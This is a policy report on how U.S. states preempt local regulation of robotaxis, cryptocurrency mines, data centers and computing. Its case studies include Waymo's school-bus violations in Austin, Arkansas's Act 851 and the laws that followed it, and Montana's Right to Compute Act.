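The federal government has traditionally set vehicle safety standards, while states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, as Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains. Driverless cars blur these roles because their software is both part of the vehicle and its driver.

*State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the District of Columbia, reproduces a table of state laws from about June 2023 that marks 17 states as preempting local authority. The number is approximate. The table does not mark Arizona or California, but WIRED's *As Robotaxis Hit City Streets, Local Officials Often Have Little Power* (2024) reported that cities in both states could do little to regulate robotaxis. The table marks Illinois, which NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an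 association of city transportation departments, lists among the states still working out their rules and likely to give cities a role.

Arizona and California were the first two states with commercial robotaxi service, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article. Most of the 17 states therefore barred local rules before any company sold driverless rides there. Nashville's transportation director, Diana Alarcon, learned from a newspaper that the cars were coming and saw them on the road the next day. Under Tennessee law, her city could only license them like cabs, she said at a conference, according to Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024).

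### What Texas forbade, and what it added in 2025

Under the main clause of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), state agencies as well as cities and counties "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on how automated vehicles operate. The law let cars run with nobody inside if they could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and had registration and insurance. Companies did not need a permit. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) noted that the law gave no state official new authority to write rules. This came close to vacuum preemption, because no regulator in Texas could add requirements if a problem appeared.

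By September 2023, three companies were operating about 125 driverless vehicles in Austin, and residents and emergency crews were reporting dangerous encounters, according to Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023). City staff believed they could legally ticket a car's owner but told a city commission they had no process for it yet, Urbanize Austin reported. That October, a city employee asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to keep its cars off the streets from 5 to 9 p.m. on Halloween, the night when the most children die in traffic, but she could not order the company to do so.

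The legislature returned to the subject in 2025 with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which passed the Senate 30 to 1 and the House 96 to 42. It made four main changes:

- A company that carries passengers or freight without a human driver needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. It must attest that its vehicles meet the law's conditions and give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should handle them.
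- The department must approve any application that meets these requirements, and the authorization does not expire.
- Police send traffic citations to the company that holds the authorization.
- The department can suspend or restrict an unsafe vehicle's authorization if its operation has caused serious injury or is likely to. It must first give the company time to correct the problem and certify the correction. A company that loses its authorization can demand a hearing, and gets the authorization back automatically if the hearing does not take place within 60 days.

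The 2025 law also narrowed the eight-year-old bar on state agencies, which can now regulate automated vehicles as long as they do not discriminate against them. It kept the bar on cities.

### Waymo and the Austin school buses

Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In 2024 the Austin school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who failed to stop, according to School Transportation News (2026). In the 2025–26 school year, the cameras caught cars operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

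Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that software updates were in place to fix the problem. The district replied on November 20 in a letter later published by the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

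Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo declined, saying its system already performed better than human drivers in the area, according to Tarantas News' *Waymo issues software recall after robotaxis passed Texas school buses*.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation on October 17, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In early December Waymo announced a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles, which for this kind of car means a software update. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better," according to The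 Washington Times' *Waymo recalling software self-driving cars amid federal probe*. Waymo acknowledged that some cars had slowed or stopped for a bus and then driven on while it was still stationary.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, then recorded two or three more violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By late January the district had counted at least four since the software update, the latest on January 19, The Verge Today reported. With the 19 in the letter, that makes at least 23.

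The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes after investigating accidents but cannot order them, opened its own investigation, which focuses on a January 12 incident and was still open in September 2026. Six vehicles passed the same stopped bus that day, according to School Bus Fleet, so human drivers make this mistake too. The violation count alone does not show whether Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers, because that depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered.

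| Body | What it could do in the winter of 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| City of Austin | Ask Waymo to change its service, but not limit its hours, routes or number of cars |
| Austin school district | Record violations, complain to Waymo and regulators |
| Local police | Cite Waymo for individual violations, which they did |
| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | Write rules under the 2025 law, but not yet enforce its permit requirement |
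| NHTSA | Investigate and seek a recall |
| NTSB | Investigate and recommend changes |

Education Week (2026) reported the police citations. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced on June 2, after most of the school year had passed, that the state had begun enforcing its authorization rules and opened a public complaint process. Even if the process had been in place in November, Waymo could have avoided a suspension by certifying that it had fixed the problem. It gave the district a similar assurance that month, but its cars kept passing buses.

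A federal recall was the right tool for fixing the software, which also ran in Waymo's other cities and which no city council could have rewritten. But the district asked only for a pause at certain hours until the fix worked. That request depended on knowing when the buses ran, and a city with ordinary power over its streets could have granted it within weeks. The pause would have had a drawback, since most people who wanted a ride at those hours would have gone with a human driver.

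NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report. It learned of the Austin pattern from the local school district, which had put cameras on its buses for other reasons. NACTO writes that city staff rarely have the data to judge how robotaxis affect traffic or safety.

### California: the state decides and San Francisco objects

California also bars its cities from making the main decisions, but it gives state regulators real powers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. It can suspend a permit if it finds the vehicles unsafe. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge for rides.

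San Francisco officials had complained for years about robotaxis that stalled in traffic or drove into fire scenes. In August 2023 the commission still allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers anywhere in the city at any hour. Days later at least ten Cruise cars stopped outside a music festival and blocked traffic, according to Route Fifty's *AVs are coming, whether local officials like it or not* (2023). After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV made the company halve its fleet.

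On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over, stopped, and moved again with her pinned underneath. *Regulating Robotaxis* recounts that Cruise described the first collisions to regulators and the public but left out the dragging. After learning about the dragging, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 because it judged the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide and later paid a $1.5 million federal fine. GM closed the business in December 2024.

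The DMV acted about three weeks after the crash, and Cruise caused some of that delay. The DMV's decision also protected cities in other states. Cruise had planned to open in Nashville on the day California shut it down, and its cars were off Austin's streets by October 31. Neither Texas nor Tennessee had chosen to stop Cruise, and no Texas agency had a permit it could suspend.

Cruise had passed every stage of California's permit process before the crash. The permits did not prevent it, but they gave the state a way to respond afterward. Viktoriya Wise, then chief of staff at San Francisco's transportation agency, said that state regulators took the city's complaints more seriously after the crash. She still wanted to know why the regulators had approved round-the-clock service at once instead of expanding it as the cars improved.

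A state that regulates lightly can also act when the harm is serious enough. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's driverless testing in March 2018, about a week after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests that regulators might have prevented the crash by asking how Uber kept its safety drivers attentive, since the driver in that car was looking at her phone.

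A 2024 California bill, SB 915, proposed letting cities set robotaxis' hours and pickup places, according to Planetizen's *California Bills Take Aim at Robotaxi Regulation* (2024). NACTO's 2026 guide still describes the state as in charge. The legislature did pass a narrower law in 2024 that lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023) pointed out the oddity that California cities can control electric scooters but have little say over driverless cars.

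California also collects data that Texas did not. Companies must report their test miles and crashes to the DMV, and robotaxi operators report trip data to the utilities commission. Researchers used the commission's data to find that Waymo's cars in San Francisco travel without a passenger more than 40 percent of the time. However, the DMV did not require crash and mileage reports from a company once it had a deployment permit.

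### What the safety data support

Supporters of preemption argue that driverless cars crash less than people do, so keeping them out of a city would lead to more deaths. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the company, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, though that figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

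Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re reported in 2024 that the cars had produced two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The Reason Foundation's *California considers more regulatory roadblocks for automated vehicles* cited an earlier study by the same partners to argue against more regulation. Waymo took part in both the crash and insurance studies, but the crash reports come from a public federal database, and the gaps are too large to dismiss as a quirk of method. However, Waymo's results are little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are, including those of Cruise, which held the same California permits.

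There is much less evidence on deaths. Self-driving vehicles had covered about 360 million miles in the United States by 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* (2026). Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.25 per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in four or five deaths over that distance, too few to measure a difference reliably. A ban in one city would therefore have led to very few additional deaths so far, although it might have led to many additional injuries. The argument that driverless cars will save lives depends on their replacing a large share of ordinary driving, and on companies being able to learn from the cities where they start.

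The data are a strong argument against banning Waymo's cars but a weaker one against the limits that Austin's school district and San Francisco wanted, which would have left most of the service running. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car that runs the same software. *Regulating Robotaxis* observes that nobody can judge such a system well without watching its long-term performance on the road. If so, some of its faults will appear only after companies deploy it, and the power to respond to them matters more than the power to approve the system beforehand.

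### Bills in 2026

The article also cites Collingridge and argues that regulation is politically easier now, while a few companies own all the robotaxis, than it will be once millions of people depend on them. In 2026, legislators were mostly considering whether to allow the cars at all. Labor groups led by the Teamsters blocked bills favorable to the industry in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). The union says it will oppose any bill that does not require a human operator and let local communities set their own rules. It represents people who drive for a living, so it supports local control partly to protect their jobs.

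Disability advocates have a different reason to want local power. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* describes how some cities tried to require wheelchair-accessible ride-hailing cars, or to charge fees to pay for them, until states preempted local authority. It predicts that laws on driverless taxis will have the same effect.

In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local rules that prohibit driverless passenger cars. The House committee that wrote this year's transportation package left it out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The package would, however, let a federal agency preempt state laws on driverless trucks that are stricter than its own rules. In 2023, state and local government associations asked Congress to preserve state and local authority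 to act against "imminent public safety hazards" on their own roads (National Conference of State Legislatures, 2023).

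## Cryptocurrency mines and data centers: Arkansas changes its law within a year

Texas took eight years to loosen its law on driverless cars, and it still gave its cities no role. Arkansas changed its law on cryptocurrency mines much faster. In April 2023, its legislature barred local rules that singled out the mines. In May 2024, nine months after the ban took effect, it restored most of local governments' power to make such rules.

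A cryptocurrency mine is a site where many computers run constantly to verify transactions in a digital currency such as bitcoin, earning new coins for the owner. The computers give off so much heat that most mines need banks of fans, which are loud.

### Eight days in the legislature

Representative Rick McClure and Senator Joshua Bryant, both Republicans, sponsored the bill that became Act 851. KUAF's *A closer look at cryptocurrency mining in Arkansas* traces its passage. McClure filed the bill on Thursday, March 30, 2023. A House committee approved it unanimously the following Monday, and the full House passed it 88 to 2 on Tuesday. The Senate approved it two days later without a dissenting vote. On Friday, April 7, the House accepted the Senate's changes, 93 to 1.

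The final text, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1799* (2023), covered sites that use more than one megawatt of power on average over a year, as well as people who mine at home. It forbade local governments to do four things:

- limit the noise of home mining, except through general noise limits
- impose any requirement on a mining business that data centers did not also face
- rezone a mine's land without following the usual zoning procedure
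- rezone land with the intent or effect of discriminating against a mine

The act came close to vacuum preemption of local rules aimed at mines, because the state set no noise standard or permit requirement of its own. The act did require miners to avoid straining the electric grid.

Bryant described the bill as a defense of property rights. He said local citizens, some of them veterans, wanted to invest millions of dollars and feared that a local government might arbitrarily force them out. Senator Bryan King, who voted for the bill but soon wanted to repeal it, blamed the end-of-session rush and a suspension of the rules for letting it "slip through", according to Blockworks' *Time is running out for Arkansas locals*.

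About a dozen mines were already operating in Arkansas that summer, so legislators could have foreseen the harm by asking the neighbors about noise. McClure later said that no one had spoken against the bill in committee or on the floor.

### The counties' race to August 1

The act was to take effect on August 1, so counties had almost four months to respond. The Association of Arkansas Counties noticed the law in May and sent its members a model noise ordinance in June. Arkansas Online reported that by late July at least a dozen counties had passed noise ordinances directed at data centers.

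The best-known complaints came from Bono, a rural community near Greenbrier in Faulkner County, where residents sued the mine's owner, NewRays One. They described a constant whine of 60 to 70 decibels, about as loud as conversation, that made it hard to sleep or sit outside, according to Little Rock Public Radio (2024). One woman told the county's legislature, the Quorum Court, that she could hear the mine inside her house four miles away. The owner put up a sound wall on one side, which mostly sent the noise toward other neighbors.

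Even so, the quorum court hesitated to single out an industry. One member, Kris Kendrick, had visited the mine and called its noise unacceptable, but he persuaded his colleagues to remove the ordinance's cryptocurrency-specific language and its requirements for noise studies and permits. Two lawyers for mining companies attended and argued that any ordinance conflicting with Act 851 would be unenforceable, even if a county passed it before August.

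### What counties could still do

Attorney General Tim Griffin addressed part of that dispute in a November 2023 opinion that McClure had requested. Ezel's *Can an Arkansas city or county ban cryptocurrency or digital asset mining* reprints the opinion. Griffin concluded that a county could not ban mines, but could enforce noise limits that predated the act and adopt new ones that applied to everyone. It could also apply operating and safety rules to mines if the same rules covered data centers.

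King and a House colleague had asked harder questions, such as whether a county could require a buffer between mines and schools. They also asked about the act's definition of "ordinance", which covered only local laws that restrict running a business from home. Read literally, that definition left a commercial mine with almost no local safety rules to obey. Ezel's *Did the AG opine on what local-government powers remain* shows that Griffin declined to answer because a mining company had just sued a county over the act.

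That company, Jones Digital, was building a mine outside DeWitt, in Arkansas County. It was willing to meet the noise limits the county set in July, but in October the county adopted stricter ones of 55 decibels by day and 45 at night. U.S. District Judge Lee Rudofsky blocked the October ordinance in November because it conflicted with Act 851, according to Arkansas Business' *DeWitt Bitcoin Mine Gets Court Victory as Judge Strikes Noise Ordinance*. Two expert witnesses testified that the mine's sound would not harm people.

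The evidence in DeWitt favored the company. Only one house stood near the site, and reporters measured highway traffic there that was louder than the October limits, according to Little Rock Public Radio's *Crypto company wins judgment in lawsuit against Arkansas County* (2024). The act worked in DeWitt as its sponsors had intended. In Bono, however, the same reporters measured up to 70 decibels just outside the mine's property, above Faulkner County's limit of 60.

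Arkansas County settled the same week the House voted to loosen the act. It agreed to pay Jones Digital $90,000 and not to adopt "discriminatory rules" against the mines. Changing the statute does not cancel a court-approved settlement, so the county may now have less power over mines than its neighbors.

### Acts 173 and 174

The legislature met again in the spring of 2024 for a session reserved mostly for the budget, in which a bill on another subject needs two-thirds approval in each chamber before it can be introduced. None of King's six proposals won that approval, but two bills that Bryant sponsored with colleagues did. Bryant called one of them "hopefully an administrative fix" to his own law (KASU, 2024). The Senate passed the two bills 26 to 3 and 32 to 0, and each received 93 votes in the House.

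Only two House members voted against both bills, according to KASU's *Arkansas lawmakers pass crypto mining regulation bills, awaiting governor's approval* (2024). Justin Gonzales, a Republican, thought the bills would let local governments "discriminate against a business just because of what it is." Andrew Collins, a Democrat, objected to the limits on foreign ownership. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders signed both bills on May 3, and they took effect that day.

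| Subject | Under Act 851 | After May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply only to mines | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Noise from home mining | Only general noise limits | No special protection |
| Rezoning a mine's land | Usual procedure, and no discrimination | Usual procedure |
| Local ordinances a mine must obey | Those on operations and safety | Any ordinance |
| Home mining | Allowed, subject to utility rules | Still allowed; local governments may not ban it or require approval |
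| Mines in industrial zones | Allowed | Still allowed |

The one surviving limit on rezoning, in the Arkansas Code's *Discrimination against digital asset mining business prohibited*, only requires local governments to follow zoning law. The protections for home mining and for mining in industrial zones, in the Code's *Digital asset mining*, have more effect. Under the industrial-zone protection, a countywide ban on mines would probably still fail wherever land is zoned for industry.

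Act 173, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Senate Bill 78* (2024), also gave the state its first noise rule. Mines must use noise-reduction techniques, such as liquid cooling or enclosing the machinery on all sides. With local approval, they may instead locate in an industrial zone or at least 2,000 feet from the nearest home or business. Anyone who owns land within 2,000 feet of a mine can sue to enforce the rule.

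Act 174, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Senate Bill 79* (2024), required every mine to get a permit from the state Oil and Gas Commission. It allowed new local rules on mines only where federal law, state law and the commission had not already addressed the subject. It also deleted Act 851's stated purpose of protecting miners from industry-specific rules. Thirteen months after passing Act 851, nearly the same legislators declared that constant noise from mines threatened public health.

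Both acts ordered owners from certain foreign countries to sell their stakes within a year. That requirement led Chief U.S. District Judge Kristine Baker to block state officials from enforcing any part of Act 174, including its permit system, on April 29, 2025. She ruled that federal law probably preempts the ownership limits and that she should not separate the permits from them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Notice of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025). The Arkansas Oil and Gas Commission stopped accepting applications and complaints. A federal appeals court heard arguments in a related case in January 2026, according to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026).

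The order did not cover Act 173, which had made the same changes to local power, so the counties kept the power they had regained. Because the state could no longer act through its permits, local rules and neighbors' lawsuits mattered more.

In October 2024 a federal court refused to block Faulkner County's 2023 noise ordinance after hearing evidence that NewRays could meet the limits, according to a summary in Midpage's *Newrays One LLC v. Faulkner County, Arkansas* (2024). The Faulkner County Quorum Court's *Proposed Ordinance 25-12* (2025) calls that ordinance insufficient and cites Act 173 as the source of the county's new authority. It is marked as approved on May 2, 2025, three days after Baker's order.

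The county's ordinance applies specifically to cryptocurrency mines. Before building, an owner must notify everyone within half a mile, commission a sound study at eight points along the property line, and prepare a noise control plan. Noise at the neighbor's property line may not exceed 60 decibels by day or 55 at night. Fines run up to $1,000 per offense, each day counts as a separate offense, and a mine in violation must shut down until it complies. The ordinance restored the cryptocurrency-specific language and the sound study that Kendrick's amendment had removed in 2023. This is good evidence that preemption, not a lack of local demand, had kept the county from adopting such rules, though the 2023 votes show that some members had their own doubts.

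### Why Arkansas corrected this law quickly

Most states that barred local pesticide rules in the 1990s have kept those laws for about thirty years. The harm from cryptocurrency mines was much easier to recognize, because neighbors heard the noise as soon as the fans started and knew which site it came from. Evidence of harm from pesticides such as chlorpyrifos took decades to emerge, and regulators disputed it.

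The mining industry was also smaller than the pesticide industry. Arkansas had about a dozen mines, most of them new, and few voters depended on them. Farmers and a large national coalition of businesses supported the pesticide makers. The counties' association read the new mining law and drafted a response before it took effect.

Bryant could also easily amend the law, which was only a year old and which he had sponsored himself. He said he wanted to manage the industry early rather than "coming back in five years when we think it's going to be a problem," White River Now reported. His reasoning is similar to Collingridge's argument that a technology is easier to control early in its development.

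Concern about foreign ownership was also a motive. News reports had connected some of the mines to Chinese owners, and Governor Sanders's spokeswoman began her explanation of the bills with the governor's record of acting against a Chinese-owned company. That concern may have won votes that complaints about noise would not have, and one state's experience is not enough to separate their effects.

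Arkansas responded more slowly to less noticeable harms from the same mines. The Greenbrier mine used 601,000 gallons of water in one month, mostly because of a leak, according to the mayor of Wooster, the town that supplied it. The legislature's 2024 findings mention water and electricity, but the state permits that might have addressed them are blocked. LegiScan's *AR SB10* (2025) shows that a 2025 bill on mines' use of water and the grid died in a Senate committee. The bill may have died for other reasons, but its failure fits the idea that legislators respond faster to noise than to harms their constituents are less likely to notice.

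### Montana's right to mine

Montana passed a similar law the same spring and has kept it. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), local governments may not keep mines out of industrial zones, impose requirements on mines that data centers do not also face, or prevent home mining except through existing noise ordinances.

Another clause, which has no counterpart in Arkansas's law, lets any mine operating by May 2, 2023, continue "regardless of any change in zoning or regulations." Read literally, it would prevent a county from shutting down one of those mines for breaking a new noise limit, even one that applied to every business. Repeal would be harder than it was in Arkansas, because owners could argue that they had invested relying on a promise with no end date.

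The rule that mines must get the same treatment as data centers protects mines only as long as local governments welcome data centers. In 2023 few people had strong views about data centers, but by 2026 many counties were trying to keep them out.

### Data centers in 2026

The AI boom raised the question of local control for much larger facilities. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), written for an environmental justice group, tracked state and federal bills on data centers. Bills on construction incentives made up about 32 percent of those in his 2025 review and 11 percent of the 473 he counted for the 2026 legislatures. By the end of July 2026, states had enacted 47 measures, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut back incentives. Some of the bills gave local governments more zoning power over data centers or required them to use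 it. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

A county can lack the power to stop a project even when no state statute preempts local rules. In early May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 to pause new data centers in unincorporated areas for a year. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued in federal court. It argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state grants them, and that these don't include the power to impose a moratorium. It also demanded compensation for the lost value of its purchase rights.

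Within about a month the county had replaced the moratorium with a review process, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Developers must now disclose a project's effects on roads, infrastructure and resources before they proceed. No judge had ruled on the moratorium. K&L Gates, a law firm that advises developers, thinks the quick repeal supports the company's view of county power. It is unclear whether the county can enforce even the review. The threat of paying damages may have mattered as much as the legal argument, especially to a small county.

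West Virginia and California have moved in opposite directions on local control of data centers. A 2025 West Virginia law keeps counties and cities from restricting large data centers certified by the state. In February 2026 the state's House approved development rules without provisions for local control or water protection, according to West Virginia Watch's *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control* (2026). California enacted laws in 2026 that give communities more control over data centers' use of electricity, land and water, as CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* (2026) reported.

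Christian Britschgi, who covers land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September 2026 that state preemption is unlikely to help data centers. Preemption has helped housing because local officials feel pressure from neighbors to block construction, while state legislators care more about growth and tend to loosen the rules. But large majorities now oppose building data centers nearby, he wrote, and governors who once courted the industry are restricting it alongside cities and counties.

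His argument is persuasive about new laws, and the enacted measures that Bernard counted support it. It applies less well to existing preemption laws, because a law like Montana's or West Virginia's stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, however unpopular data centers become. Britschgi sees more support for the industry in Washington, where officials worry about losing an AI race, and he notes that Congress has overridden local zoning before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

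## Right-to-compute laws: Montana and the bills modeled on it

Montana's right-to-mine law bars local governments from treating cryptocurrency mines worse than data centers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, protects data centers themselves and nearly every other use of a computer. It requires government restrictions on computing to pass a test much like strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to a law. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, called it the first law of its kind.

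The pesticide and ride-hailing statutes barred local rules. Montana's right-to-compute law, SB 212, still lets a city restrict a computing technology, but only if the city can prove that the restriction is necessary. How much power the city keeps depends on what counts as proof and how much evidence exists when the city needs it.

### What SB 212 covers

The act's main clause allows government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This is the language of strict scrutiny, which requires the government to justify a rule with evidence and show that a less restrictive one would not work. Courts normally uphold economic regulation unless a challenger shows that it has no reasonable connection to a legitimate goal.

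The act is broad because of how it defines two terms. "Computational resources" are any tools or systems, digital or analog, that facilitate the computation, storage, transmission or use of information. Examples in the definition include hardware, software, sensors, networks, platforms and machine learning, but read literally it also covers analog storage such as a filing cabinet. "Government actions" include "any law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common or intended use of those resources. The words "test" and "permit" matter for AI because many proposed AI regulations would require companies to test a system or get approval before releasing it.

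The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means can achieve. It lists four examples:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by an AI system develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content while knowing what it is
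- preventing or abating common-law nuisances created by physical data centers

The list is open-ended, so a court could accept other interests, but a government with a listed interest has a much stronger case. Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, an article from a think tank that supports the law, quotes a version limited to interests "in public health or safety", a limit that the enacted text does not contain. The listed examples are mostly harms that people already recognized in 2025. They include fraud and noisy buildings, but not an AI system that gives dangerous medical advice, unless a court treats the advice as deception or as synthetic content that someone knowingly distributed.

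The act's main clause may narrow its reach, because it covers restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A city could argue that the test therefore applies only to rules that invade one of those rights, and that an ordinary safety rule does not. A company could answer that the act's findings describe the use of computers as part of those rights and apply the test to "any restrictions". The act would add little to existing constitutional law on the city's reading, while nearly every local rule about software would need a full justification on the company's. No court appears to have chosen between them yet.

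The word "lawful" causes a similar problem. If a county bans a use of AI, that use is no longer lawful, and a literal reader could conclude that the act stops protecting it. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would leave the act with no effect.

### From a shutdown requirement to a risk policy

The one duty SB 212 places on companies is to write a risk management policy for critical infrastructure facilities that AI controls. Legislators adopted it in place of an earlier requirement, described in the bill's original title as "shutdown capabilities," that operators keep the ability to disable the AI's control and hand the facility back to people.

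The new duty is much weaker. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system. The policy must be "reasonable" and consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act does not require the operator to file the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one.

The duty also applies only to "critical" AI systems, meaning those that make or are a substantial factor in a "consequential decision," a term the act does not define. The act excludes systems that communicate in ordinary language and have an acceptable use policy banning unlawful content, as most commercial chatbots do. A utility that used such a system to help run its control room could argue that the act did not require it to have a policy.

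A shutdown requirement would have been useful in the situation Collingridge worried about, because an operator who can switch a system off can limit a failure that nobody foresaw. A policy written from existing guidance is better suited to the failures its writers already had in mind.

Apart from this duty, SB 212 sets no rules for AI companies or data centers. Outside critical infrastructure, it therefore comes close to vacuum preemption of any local AI rule that fails the test.

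### The model bill and Ohio's version

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers the *Right to Compute Act* as a model bill to legislators in other states. It repeats Montana's test and definitions almost word for word and leaves blanks for the state's name and constitutional provisions. It appears to have been copied from Montana's act. The model has nine sections but refers four times to "sections 1 through 7", which matches the seven sections of Montana's act that went into the state code. It also keeps Montana's example about risk management policies for critical infrastructure but omits the duty to write them.

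The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) would change more. It would bar any "political subdivision or state agency" from restricting a person's lawful use, development, deployment or possession of a computational resource unless the restriction passes the test. Its definition of "state agency" excludes the General Assembly, so the legislature could regulate AI without meeting the test. Cities, counties and agencies would also have to stop enforcing existing rules that fail the test.

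| | Montana's SB 212 | ALEC's model bill | Ohio's HB 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | State, counties, cities and every branch of government | Same | Local governments and state agencies, but not the legislature |
| Test | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored | Same | Narrowly tailored |
| Listed interest in nuisances | Preventing or abating them, at data centers | Same | Remediating them, for any computational resource |
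| AI in critical infrastructure | Risk policy after deployment | No duty | Risk policy before deployment or within a reasonable time after |
| Status | Law since 2025 | Offered to legislators | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |

An amendment to Ohio's bill removed "preventing" public nuisances from the listed interests, according to a synopsis by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research staff. The remaining wording covers remediating them. A city could cite the list once a server building was keeping people awake, but it would have a harder time defending a rule meant to keep the building from becoming a nuisance.

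The committee reported the amended bill on June 10, 2026, the latest action listed by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy in *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. If the bill passes, Ohio's cities could challenge it under the home-rule amendment, as they challenged the state's ban on local tobacco rules.

### A county after two incidents

The test is hardest to pass when a technology is new and its harms are not yet well documented. In a hypothetical Montana county, several assisted-living homes have bought an AI system that answers residents' calls at night and decides whether to wake a nurse. In one month, two residents with stroke symptoms call for help, and the system advises both to rest. The county, which in this example has the power under other state law to regulate the homes in this way, wants to require that a person handle these calls for the next six months.

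The ordinance is a government action, and the software is a computational resource. The county would first argue that a rule about emergency calls does not infringe anyone's right to property or expression. It would have to pass the act's test only if the judge disagreed.

It would have little trouble showing that its goal is important, since preventing deaths is surely an interest of the highest order, even though it isn't on the list. Necessity would be harder to show, because two missed emergencies might mean that the system is dangerous, or they might be bad luck, since nurses miss emergencies too.

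Suppose, for example, that human staff miss one emergency in every 1,000 night calls, and that the system has handled 800 calls. If the system were exactly as good as the staff, it would still have about a 19 percent chance of missing two or more emergencies. A lawyer for the company could fairly tell the judge that the record does not show whether the system performs differently from the staff.

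Now suppose the system actually misses emergencies at three times the staff's rate. The county would need roughly 3,200 calls to have a little over an 80 percent chance of ruling out bad luck by the usual statistical standard. By then the system would have missed about ten emergencies, six more than the staff would have. Courts don't require that standard, and a judge might be satisfied with the two incidents and a doctor's testimony. But requiring stricter proof would mean more people are hurt while the county collects it.

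Narrow tailoring raises the same difficulty. The company would propose milder remedies, such as warning families, updating the software, or having a nurse review the recordings each morning. The county would have to show that these would not work, though it could not have tried them yet. Waymo told Austin's school district that a software update had fixed its problem with school buses, and only further violations showed that it had not. Under ordinary review, the county would probably win on the two incidents alone.

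The county's best first step might be to make the homes keep records of every call and report every missed emergency. A reporting rule arguably does not restrict how anyone uses the system, so it may fall outside the act. It would also produce the evidence needed to defend a stronger rule. The company could object that a mandatory report is a "condition", one of the government actions the act lists. The families could sue for damages in the meantime, since a jury verdict is hard to describe as something a government entity "enacted".

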